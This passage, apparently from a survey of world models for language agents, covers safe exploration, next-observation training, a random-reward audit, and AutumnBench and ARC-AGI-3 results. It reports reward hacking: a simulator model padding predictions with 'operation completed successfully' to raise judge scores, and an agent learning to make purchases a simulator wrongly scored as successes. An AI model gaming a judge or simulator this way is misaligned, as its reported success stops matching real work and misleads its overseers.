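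How well this works depends on the environment. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that in a simulated science laboratory, three examples raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy at predicting the next state from 57% to 73%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, models given examples reached only about 55%. At that rate, a model would predict three steps in a row correctly about 17% of the time. Training a model to predict better can raise these figures. Without such training, notes about a website are more useful for warning an agent about its next click than for simulating a whole visit.

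### When a trial click is real

An agent explores by trying actions to find out what they do. On a live website, some of those actions will buy, send or delete something. The agent that deleted a bank card was practising in a simulation, but in a real account it would have removed a real card. Fixed clicking rules carry the same risk. Hwang and colleagues also tested their agent on 136 real websites, which it explored first. On such sites, a rule to click each new element needs an exception for buttons like "Place order".

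*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training agents by reinforcement learning, says that agents that can take real actions must, without exception, train on a copy of the site, on a mock back end that only simulates carrying out requests, or in a dry-run mode. The same reasoning applies to an agent that explores to write notes.

An agent can explore some actions on a live system instead of a copy. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes by how fully someone could reverse their effects. They put 333 in the safest class, which covers tools that only read data, and 115 in the least reversible one. An agent could explore most of the first group on a live system. However, the labels are drafts, and when one author reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, he chose a less reversible class for 67. An agent also can't rely on the tags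 that many tools carry, such as "read-only" or "destructive", because classes derived from those tags differed from the draft labels for about a quarter of the tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare.

An agent can undo an action exactly only if three conditions hold. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must have the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. A private file can meet all three. An email fails the third as soon as somebody reads it, even if there is a backup. Restoring a file can also do harm if it erases work that a colleague has added since.

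"Reset" can refer to several operations. *PrecogUI* (2026) distinguishes pressing "Back", restarting a task from a known starting point, and restoring a saved state of the whole system, which its agent can do only in an emulator. None of the three can reverse a payment. Resets can also be incomplete. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that many agent frameworks restore the files in a sandbox (an isolated copy of a computer system) but not its running programs, which may still hold data from files that no longer exist. An agent exploring such a sandbox could record a rule that is true only of the half-restored state. Reversal is even rarer outside sandboxes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back mistakes of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

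An agent that explores a sandbox learns how the copy behaves, which may differ from the real site or app. If a mock payment service approves every card, the agent won't learn that a bank can decline one. The results of the most dangerous actions are also the hardest to imitate, since they depend on banks, couriers and other people. An agent that explores safely is therefore likely to know least about the actions with the most serious consequences. Ye and colleagues instruct their agent to note which actions are reversible, but it can discover by experiment that an action is irreversible only after taking it.

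Exploration can also put private information into memory. In a sample of Preping's notes from AppWorld, the agent recorded which app holds the user's stored passwords. This was useful for inventing feasible tasks, but in a real account, anyone who obtained the notes would learn where the passwords are kept. Choi and colleagues recommend using sandboxes, granting the minimum necessary permissions and logging every action. They advise against building memory from private or high-stakes systems without explicit safeguards.

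If there is no copy of a site to practice on, an agent can still explore the live site and stop before the final click of a transaction. On an airline's site, for example, it can fill in the booking form, read the confirmation page and record that the next button charges the card, then leave that button unclicked until a user wants the flight.

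## Does training an agent to predict help it act?

Training a language model to predict what an environment will return after each action can store knowledge of that environment in the model's weights rather than in written notes. Agents trained this way usually complete more tasks, but an experiment from September 2026 suggests that most of the improvement can come from something other than better prediction.

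### Predicting the next observation

The training data comes from recordings of agents at work. Each example contains the history so far and the agent's next action, and the model has to predict the observation that followed. If the action is a command to count the bytes in a file, the correct answer is the terminal's output. Failed attempts are as usable as successful ones, because the recording shows what the environment returned either way.

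In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce the recorded reply word for word. In reinforcement learning, it reasons first and then writes a prediction, which is scored on how closely it resembles the real reply, so differences in wording can matter less. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, one model predicted that a countertop would hold a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. It actually held 12 objects, including two butter knives, two forks and a spoon. The prediction matches the text poorly but is roughly right about what people keep on countertops.

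### Qwen-AgentWorld

Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, describe two language models from Alibaba's Qwen team, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, that they trained to simulate environments. The training drew on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven domains: software tools, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The models receive screens as text descriptions instead of images. Training had three stages:

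1. The models continued their pretraining on recorded interactions and on specialist texts, since predicting the replies of a hospital's computer system takes some medical knowledge. Replies that merely repeated the agent's input counted for little.
2. Supervised training on 7,094 examples taught the models to reason before predicting.
3. Reinforcement learning on about 92,000 examples made the predictions more accurate. Most of the reward came from a language model that judged five qualities, such as factual accuracy and consistency, and the rest from programs that checked some answers exactly.

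During the third stage, the model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions. These phrases raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. The exact checks were one of the remedies.

Zuo and colleagues built AgentWorldBench to test the models. A judge compares 2,170 predictions with the real replies and scores them out of 100. Training raised the smaller model's score from 47.7 to 56.4 and the larger one's from 54.7 to 58.7. GPT-5.4, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, scored 58.3. The larger model's lead over it is tiny, so its gain from training is better evidence that the training worked. No model scored above 38 on web search, where the reply depends on the contents of the web. Written knowledge can also improve prediction. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) reports gains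 of six to seven points for general-purpose models given a structured "worldbook" built from recordings, along with software to run the simulation.

In another test, Zuo and colleagues ran the third stage on terminal data alone. The terminal score rose by 14 points, but the scores for web search and software engineering also rose, by 12 and 11.5 points. They conclude that the model learned how environments respond in general. However, the gains in the other domains appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may partly have learned what kind of answer the judge prefers.

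### A simulator for training other agents

Just as Dreamer trains its policy on rollouts, a language agent can practise in a world model that generates the reply to each of its commands. Zuo and colleagues used the larger model to simulate 4,000 environments for OpenClaw, a platform for agents that handle email, files and scheduling. OpenClaw had not appeared in the world model's training. An agent that practised in these environments improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of such work and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, simulated the environments instead, the agent scored only 66.7 and 47.8, so the quality of the simulation mattered.

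For agents that call software tools, plain simulation lowered success on the Tool Decathlon benchmark from 32.4% to 31.5%. Success rose to 36.1% when the simulator also received instructions on how to respond, including which errors to inject and which results to withhold.

Most surprisingly, training with a simulated search engine raised an agent's score on real search tasks from 34.0 to 50.3, while training with a live one raised it to 45.6. The simulator invented whole sets of facts, such as a smartphone market in 2029, so the agent had to search instead of answering from memory. The simulator also had instructions to keep full answers out of its search results, so the agent learned to open the pages. The agent trained with live search opened fewer pages because the real results often contained enough information. A filter that shortened real search results might have taught the same habit,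 so the comparison is stronger evidence for controlling what an agent sees than for simulating it.

Simulators also make mistakes that a learning agent can exploit. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for WebShop with a different world model, which predicted both the shop's pages and whether the purchase had succeeded. After 120 updates, the agent bought exactly the right item in 51.5% of tests, compared with 65.0% for an agent trained in WebShop itself. In 1,024 attempts, the number of failed purchases that the simulator counted as successes rose from 37 after 30 updates to 131 after 75, while the number of successful purchases it counted as failures barely changed. The agent was evidently learning to make purchases that the simulator wrongly counted as successes, which is model exploitation during training.

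The best result came from an agent that spent its first 30 updates in the real program, then trained on a random half of the tasks there and the other half in simulation. It reached 68.5% after 150 updates, compared with 63.5% for training only in the real program. The exact ranking is uncertain because there were 200 test tasks and a dip to 52.5% during training. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a related problem called hallucination drift, in which a simulator's replies become less realistic as the agent reaches situations missing from the simulator's training data.

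### Prediction as preparation for acting

The other use of next-observation training is to improve the agent itself. Zuo and colleagues took a 35-billion-parameter model that had no prior world-model training, ran only the third stage of training on it, and tested it as an agent. The training consisted of single predictions, with no tool calls or tasks to complete.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
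|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday computer work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday computer work) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

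Zuo and colleagues attribute these gains to better predictions made while the agent reasons. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the model predicted that a routing rule would be enough, and it kept adjusting such rules until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server checks whether a recipient exists before consulting any routing rule, so the model added the address to the list of known recipients and completed the task. Across Terminal-Bench, the share of correct predictions in the model's reasoning rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

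This explanation is plausible, but the same training came before both the better predictions and the better actions. Zuo and colleagues would have needed a model trained for just as long without learning correct predictions to separate the effect of learning to predict from the effect of training in general.

### An audit with wrong answers and coin flips

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison on Reinforcement World Model Learning, a simpler method that Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had introduced in February. An agent first gathers experience in an environment, then practises predicting what followed each action. A separate network turns the prediction and the real observation into vectors, and the prediction earns a reward of 1 if the vectors are similar enough and 0 otherwise. The agent writes eight predictions for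 each example, and training reinforces the ones that scored above the group's average.

In ALFWorld, this prediction training raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 13.0% to 32.6% without any task reward. Adding training on task success raised it to 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for task-success training alone. Supervised training on the same predictions lowered success to 2.8%. Yu and colleagues also trained a model that was rewarded only for using the right format. It reached 15.1%, and they concluded that the gains came from learning about the environment.

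Che and colleagues used the same base model and compared four conditions:

- **No training.** The base model acts as it is.
- **True observations.** The reward depends on similarity to what really happened next.
- **Mismatched observations.** The reward depends on similarity to an observation from a different example. If the agent opened a fridge, the target might describe its arrival at a desk.
- **Coin flip.** Each prediction earns 1 or 0 at random, whatever it says.

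The last three used the same 20,000 examples, prompts and training settings. Each agent then attempted every ALFWorld task 64 times. In one version of the test, the agent chose from a list of currently possible actions. In the other, it knew only the general types of action and had to write out each one itself. All the figures are percentages.

| Training | Correct predictions | One try, with list | 64 tries, with list | One try, no list | 64 tries, no list |
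|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 9.0 | 52.9 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.5 | 70.8 |
| Coin flip | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 | 74.1 |

The columns for 64 tries show the share of tasks the agent solved at least once. With the list, mismatched observations made the model much worse at predicting than before training, but preserved 89% of the gain in single-try success. Coin flips preserved 73% of it. Without the list, true observations produced the worst agent of the three.

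With the list, correct targets raised single-try success by 2.75 points over mismatched targets and by almost 7 over coin flips. The advantage over mismatched targets disappeared when the agent had eight tries. Che and colleagues conclude that correct content mainly helps an agent pick the right action more reliably, while training of any kind widens the range of tasks it can solve at all. For many users the first effect matters more, because an agent that books the wrong flight can't simply try again.

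The format-only result from Yu and colleagues seems to contradict the coin-flip result, but the training algorithm probably explains the difference. The model learns only from differences in reward within a group of eight predictions. If all eight are in the right format, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, so the format-only model may hardly have changed during training. Eight coin flips all agree in only about one group in 128, so the coin-flip model kept changing throughout its training.

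Some arbitrary rewards worked better than others. Che and colleagues computed rewards from the true observations but shuffled them within each group, so a good prediction could receive a bad prediction's score. This lowered single-try success with the list from 37.3% to 28.4%. Shuffling rewards computed from mismatched observations lowered it from 34.6% to 31.7%, even though the model's predictions became far more accurate.

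### What the training changed

Che and colleagues found that all the trained agents repeated themselves less and compared options more often than the untrained agent. With the list, the untrained agent spent 24.7% of its steps repeating a cycle of actions and observations, while the trained agents spent between 1.9% and 3.3%. Coin-flip training raised the share of sampled steps in which the agent compared options from 7.7% to 12.7%. A second language model counted these comparisons, and it was not fully reliable on a related measure. A review confirmed only 40 of 60 steps that it had labeled as the agent changing its mind.

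In one case, an agent trained on mismatched observations had to heat an apple. It reasoned that the microwave would not work because there was no apple inside, and considered the stove. Despite this wrong prediction, it then tried the microwave, which worked, and finished the task.

Much of the gain may come from a more basic change, with the agent learning to write actions that the environment accepts. This seems to be a different skill from predicting what an action will do. Even with the list, 63% of the untrained agent's steps produced no action that the environment carried out. After training, this failure rate was between 14% and 20%. Without the list, it fell from 98% to 65% after training with true observations, 50% with mismatched ones and 56% with coin flips. This order matches that of the single-try results.

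The agents had nonetheless learned very different things about ALFWorld. Che and colleagues stopped them at 710 moments and measured how strongly each favoured the true next observation over a wrong one. The typical odds in favour of the true observation were almost 10,000 times higher for the agent trained on true observations than for the one trained on mismatched ones. After reasoning, the two chose similar actions. The agent trained on true observations had a better world model but made little use of it. Neither agent is competent enough for the proof about general agents to apply.

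### How far the audit reaches

The main experiments used one small model from 2024, and random rewards have odd effects on models in its family. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the training algorithm strengthens behaviors the model already has. Another, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports, is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that two versions of one OLMo-2 model responded differently to the same answers with the same random rewards. A different model might therefore gain nothing from random rewards in ALFWorld.

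There is less evidence from outside ALFWorld. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, no agent succeeded in more than 1.7% of single tries, which is too few to show much about how to train a useful agent. In the audit's second training method, the model learns to match the word probabilities of a teacher that has seen the next observation, either true or mismatched. Single-try success with the list was again less than three points higher with true observations, but this test had no coin-flip condition. On VisualWebArena, where agents use websites through screenshots, coin-flip training raised the share of tasks solved within 64 tries from 34.8% to 39.8%, or by ten tasks out of 201. Che and colleagues did not train an agent on true observations there, so their effect is unknown. They also don't report how much results vary between training runs, which makes the gap of 2.75 points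 hard to interpret.

The audit casts doubt on the explanation for Qwen-AgentWorld's gains from preparation, but not on the gains themselves. The third stage, which produced those gains, resembles the method in the audit, and Zuo and colleagues did not repeat it with mismatched replies. Their model made more correct predictions during reasoning, but that doesn't confirm the explanation, because the coin-flip model also became better at predicting. However, their model could already repair software in 64% of cases before the training, so it had much less to gain from learning to issue valid actions and avoid loops. Correct content may therefore account for more of its improvement.

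The audit does not affect Qwen-AgentWorld's prediction scores, which come from comparisons with real replies, or its use as a simulator, where the agent learns from the content of the replies. The weak results with Qwen3.6-Plus and with uninstructed simulation show that not just any simulator will work for training.

The audit also does not test whether correct predictions help an agent that consults them. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an ALFWorld agent proposed four actions at each step. A world model predicted the result of each action, and a second network, trained on task rewards, estimated the chance of success from that predicted result. The agent succeeded in 66.4% of games when it took the action with the highest estimate, compared with 56.9% when it took its most frequent proposal. With the real results in place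 of the predictions, the rate was 70.4%. With an untrained world model, it was 61.7%, so learning to predict ALFWorld contributed about half of the 9.5-point gain.

Gao and colleagues then trained the agent to prefer the actions that these comparisons favoured. Its success rate when acting alone rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. The same amount of training towards the actions it proposed most often left the rate at 56.9%, so the gain here came from the content of the comparisons rather than from training alone. The world model predicted 99.7% of observations exactly when they followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% when they revealed new objects.

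## AutumnBench and ARC-AGI-3: working out unfamiliar environments

Language models are trained on a lot of text about kitchens, so a model acting in ALFWorld can guess most of the rules it needs. AutumnBench and ARC-AGI-3 remove most of that advantage by using small invented worlds. In AutumnBench, an agent explores a world freely and then answers questions about it. In ARC-AGI-3, it plays a game without instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal.

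### Exploring first, then answering questions

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues introduced AutumnBench in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* in October 2025 and later revised it. Each of its 43 environments is a grid of coloured squares, usually 16 by 16. Some resemble Atari games or the strategy game Nim, and others imitate growing plants or sandcastles. In 17 of the environments, the same action in the same state can have different results. The agent can press an arrow key, click on a square, wait, or reset the environment to its starting state.

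Every problem has two phases. In the interaction phase, the agent explores without reward, as Plan2Explore does, and decides when to stop. It knows what kind of question will follow but not the details. In the test phase, it faces a version of the environment with something hidden, a rule changed or a goal added. The score depends only on what the agent does in this phase, so the same test works for a person, a neural network or a hand-written program.

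Each environment comes with three kinds of question, for a total of 129 problems. A treasure hunt that Warrier and colleagues wrote in the benchmark's programming language can illustrate them. Arrow keys move a grey probe, a blue bar shows roughly how far the probe is from the nearest treasure, and clicking on a hidden treasure reveals it.

- **Fill in a hidden part.** The agent watches a recording in which a mask eventually covers part of the grid, and picks the missing piece of the last frame from six options. If the mask covered the probe, the agent could work out its position from the recorded key presses and the blue bar.
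- **Notice a changed rule.** The agent acts in the environment until one of the rules changes, then names the first frame that the old rules could not have produced. For example, the up key might start moving the probe down.
- **Reach a target state.** The agent sees a pattern for part of the grid and has to produce it, this time with no reset. The pattern might show the probe next to a revealed treasure.

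Like the detours in Manhattan that defeated the taxi networks, these questions take an agent away from the sequences it has already seen.

### How people and models scored

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. They gave five models from 2025 one attempt each, and later added Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. People did better than all five original models in every environment and on every kind of question. People scored 90.2%. The models' scores are below, in percent.

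| Model | Overall | Hidden part | Changed rule | Target state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6 | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9 | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4 | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7 | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 |

The human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts, not the average, so a problem that only five people out of 20 solved still counts as solved. Different people can supply the score for different problems, so the overall 90.2% is not any one person's score. Warrier and colleagues chose this measure because online participants vary a lot in how hard they try. That is a reasonable concern, but the measure still compares one attempt by a model with roughly the fifth-best of 20 attempts by people.

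However, the models' scores are worse than they look. Guessing gives 17% on the hidden-part questions. On the changed-rule questions, an agent that names a frame too late still earns partial credit, never less than about 0.2. An agent that always triggered the change and then named a frame far too late would therefore score about 20%, and no model did much better. Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that acts at random. Given 1,000 steps, it reached the target state in 40% of cases on average, more than any of the five models from 2025, although the models may have used far fewer steps.

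The presentation of the problems may have lowered the models' scores. People got a tutorial and watched a moving picture, while models read each grid as a long list of colour words. The wording of the prompt also affected scores, with Claude 4 Sonnet scoring between 6% and 26% across four versions on a sample of eight environments.

A low score is not always due to a bad world model, either. Warrier and colleagues gave one program access to each environment's code, which is as good as a world model can be. It still did significantly worse than people on all three kinds of question. On the target-state questions, it searched no more than ten moves ahead, so it missed longer solutions even though it could predict the result of any move that didn't involve randomness.

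Humans' 50-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 dates from early 2026. Nobody appears to have published AutumnBench scores for the much stronger models released later that year.

### Resets as experiments

People reset at least once in every environment, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat most of what they had just done, with a small variation. Warrier and colleagues measured how much of the action sequence before a reset reappeared in the same order after it, and found an average of 64% for people and between 19% and 36% for the models.

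Experimenters isolate causes this way. If two runs differ in only one action and the rules involve no chance, that action must have caused any difference in the outcome. However, the evidence that resets helped is only a correlation, because Warrier and colleagues did not control how many resets anyone used.

Waiting is another experiment that the models neglected. In one environment, Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the right arrow and saw a blue square move left, then pressed the left arrow and saw it move right. After a few more key presses, it noted that the left key moves the square right and the other three keys move it left. But this is one of the 17 environments with random behaviour, and the square evidently moves by itself. Claude could have discovered this by doing nothing for a few steps.

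In the test-phase recording, the square moved up and down with no key pressed. Claude noticed the contradiction. It then explained the movement as gravity, as an oscillation and finally as a steady upward drift, without considering that it might be random. Warrier and colleagues report that models often kept applying the rules they had learned while exploring, even after noting that the test contradicted them.

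Each environment's program contains conditional rules, such as what happens after a click on a certain object. Claude triggered 82.5% of these rules while exploring, compared with 92.5% for people. Models scored somewhat higher in environments where they triggered more rules. But this ten-point gap is too small to explain the 65-point gap in final scores, so the models' main difficulty was probably drawing the right conclusions from what they saw.

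### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released its first interactive reasoning benchmark in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The benchmark has 135 hand-made games, 25 of them public. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. A player has up to five keys and, in some games, a click or an undo. Nothing moves until the player acts. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player can't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go".

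The instructions tell an agent only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to discover what the keys do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, the first easy enough that random play sometimes completes it. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. They can also add new rules, as *Memento 3* (2026) points out, so the agent has to keep revising its model of the game as it plays.

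AutumnBench lets an agent explore for as long as it likes and then states the goal. ARC-AGI-3 has no separate exploration phase, and every exploratory action lowers the score. If people who completed a level typically needed h actions and the agent needed a, the agent's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%, although official tests stop an agent at five times the human number. Thinking costs nothing, however long it takes. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third.

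An agent can therefore make some progress and still score near zero. One that completed only the first of five levels, in a tenth of the games, at half the human efficiency, would score about 0.17%. When the benchmark came out, the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

The Foundation reports that humans can solve all of the games. It had ten people try each game and kept only the games that at least two people completed. This standard is about as generous as AutumnBench's, since both required roughly a fifth of the people to succeed. The human action count also comes only from people who completed the level.

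### True observations and false rules

In spring 2026, the Foundation went through 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures:

- **A true local effect in a false world model.** The model saw correctly what an action did but drew the wrong general rule from it, or none.
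- **A familiar game in place of the real one.** The model decided that it was playing Tetris, Breakout or Sokoban and acted accordingly.
- **A level completed without understanding.** The model won by luck or with a wrong theory, then carried the theory into the next level.

In a game called cn04, Opus 4.7 correctly learned what some actions did but formed a false model of the game as a whole. By step 23, it had found that it could rotate a shape and then put it in place, which was how to make progress. It then concluded that the aim was to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was treating changes in the top row of the screen as a sign of progress. Both ideas were wrong, and it scored 0%. In another game, cd82, it found within six steps that one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, but it never combined these actions to copy the small picture in the corner, which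 was the goal.

The cd82 failure would not show up in a test of next-frame prediction, because Opus had identified what the two keys did but did not connect them to the goal. ARC-AGI-3 tests that connection together with the dynamics.

The two models had different weaknesses. Opus quickly settled on a theory and acted on it even when it was wrong. In a game called ka59, it completed the first level in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea among many others but did not commit to it. In a game based on reflections, it named the mirror effect, then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode to see its explanations, so its behaviour in the official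 test may have differed somewhat.

Completing a level is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the game. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), which examines a smaller Qwen model on the public games, also points out that a success can be consistent with several competing explanations.

*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) examines learning the rules separately from finding the goal. The researchers trained a small network to predict the next frame in some of the public games, then tested it on others while updating its weights after every step. They tracked 69 rules, such as "this tile rotates whatever is on it", and counted how many times each had to occur before the network predicted its effects with an average accuracy of at least 70%. The network reached that accuracy for half of the rules within 36 occurrences, but for only a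 fifth within ten. Without the weight updates, it did so for almost none.

Onoda and colleagues then used the network to guide a simple program that explores each game by looking for new situations. This raised the program's score from 0.17% to 0.52%. Accurate prediction is of limited use to an agent that does not know its goal. Even with a perfect predictor in place of the network, the program scored only 1.44% and completed no level in four of the 20 games.

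### From below 1% to 100%

The failures in GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did not last long. These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, with their listed dates.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
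| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Smaller and cheaper models are still far behind. In October and November, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%.

GPT-6 Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, also learned with little experience. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could complete the games.

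An agent can take fewer actions and still be expensive to run. Astra's best run on the 55 test-set games cost about $18,800, or $340 per game, whereas the Foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted. The score measures how much experience an agent needs in the environment, which matters most where actions are slow, expensive or risky.

### Symbolic notes and home-made tools

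In the Foundation's standard test, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra developed a shorthand for them. In a game with adjustable arms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for three changes in order, where 8 and 10 are the colours of the arms. It recorded the controls as "rotate=(49,18)", meaning that clicking that square rotates something. In another game, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" meant that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

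These notes contain both temporary and lasting knowledge. The player's position is out of date after the next move, and the plan is useless once Astra has carried it out. But the fact that a certain control rotates things is part of the game's dynamics, so Astra can reuse it as long as that control stays in place. Only this lasting knowledge belongs in a persistent world model.

The Foundation also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run programs. A harness is the software around a language model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and decides what it remembers. In the maze game tu93, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then added one for fighting guards and another for predicting moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened, so it could catch errors in its model of the game. Some agents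 [use program-writing as their main method](#) from the start, but nothing in the design required Astra to write these programs.

These results are not comparable with those of the human testers, who had no notepad and no computer to program. The results are still good evidence of a working world model, because a program that predicts where a patrol will be next has to contain a rule for how patrols move.

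### What the agent carries from one move to the next

Astra's score depended heavily on its memory. Its best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other official harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Reasoning state preserved |
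|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's weights and the games were the same throughout, so the difference of between 36 and 81 points comes from what the agent could carry forward. Where both harnesses solved a game, the one that preserved reasoning was also 3.7 times as fast and used half as many tokens, presumably because the model didn't have to work the same things out again.

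An agent that relies on notes must decide what to write down before it knows what will matter. Learning a world model before the tasks arrive poses the same difficulty. A detail that seems irrelevant on the second level may be needed to solve the fifth. More reasoning effort generally helped Astra when it had only its notes, perhaps because it chose better what to keep, but made little difference when its reasoning state was preserved.

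Preserved reasoning, the usual explanation for the gap, does not easily account for the bottom row. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet its score still rose by 61 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping earlier frames and moves in the conversation, which lets Astra refer back to the evidence as well as its conclusions. The Foundation did not test the effects of keeping the reasoning and keeping the frames and moves separately.

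The agent played best with this kind of memory, which is also the hardest for outsiders to inspect. Anyone can read Astra's notes and check whether it has understood the rotating control, but the Foundation cannot see the reasoning state that OpenAI's system preserves.

The harness also matters when comparing scores over the year. The results list evidently includes scores from the harness that preserves reasoning, because GPT-6's entry is far above what Astra scored with notes alone. Astra's best published score with only its own notes, as in the launch tests, is 62.7%, which is still more than a hundred times the best score in March.

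Harnesses had also helped weaker models, though not reliably. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 50.2% on the public games for GPT-5.5 agents that stored a world model as code and kept a memory, compared with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 alone on the private games, which are harder. The Foundation warns that people who build harnesses often know the public games, so their own understanding can account for part of such a gain. *Guessing Without Momentum* notes that extra descriptions and checks use up context and computation, so they can improve a model's next answer without helping it complete more levels.

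### Short games with fixed rules

ARC-AGI-3 is now too easy to show differences between the best models, and its games leave out much of what makes real environments hard to learn. ARC Prize itself says the games have deterministic, closed-ended rules and goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, so a single trial shows what an action does in a given state. An agent never has to work out whether it saw a rule or a coincidence, which Claude 4 Sonnet got wrong with the wandering square. Perfect play in ARC-AGI-3 therefore does not show that an agent can learn a random environment, where it must repeat an action often enough to estimate how likely each result is. An agent would need that skill on a website whose payment page fails one time in 50. The models of 2025 did better in AutumnBench's random environments than in its deterministic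 ones, so random environments are not always harder overall.

The games are also closed, in that nobody else acts in them, nothing happens while the agent thinks, and a fixed program determines everything the agent can discover. A failed attempt loses points but does no lasting damage, so an agent can test what a button does without first considering whether it should, as it would have to in a live shop or a bank account.

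Finally, the games are short. The designers aimed for games people could finish within about 20 minutes, and the agent starts each one with no record of the others. What it learns on the first level helps on the sixth, so the benchmark tests whether a world model persists through a game, but not whether the agent can keep that model for weeks alongside models of other environments, or correct it when a familiar environment changes. AutumnBench includes rule changes, but they come soon after the agent finishes exploring, and the agent knows that one is coming.

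## Updating a world model without forgetting

An agent that plays a 20-minute game can discard its world model afterwards. An agent that works in one house or on one website for a year has to keep its model correct, and the model can become inaccurate in two ways. The environment may change, as when a motor wears out or a shop redesigns its checkout page. The agent may also reach places it has not explored, for which the model has no training data.

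Training a neural network world model further on the agent's recent experience, the obvious way to update it, tends to erase older knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

### How new data erases old knowledge

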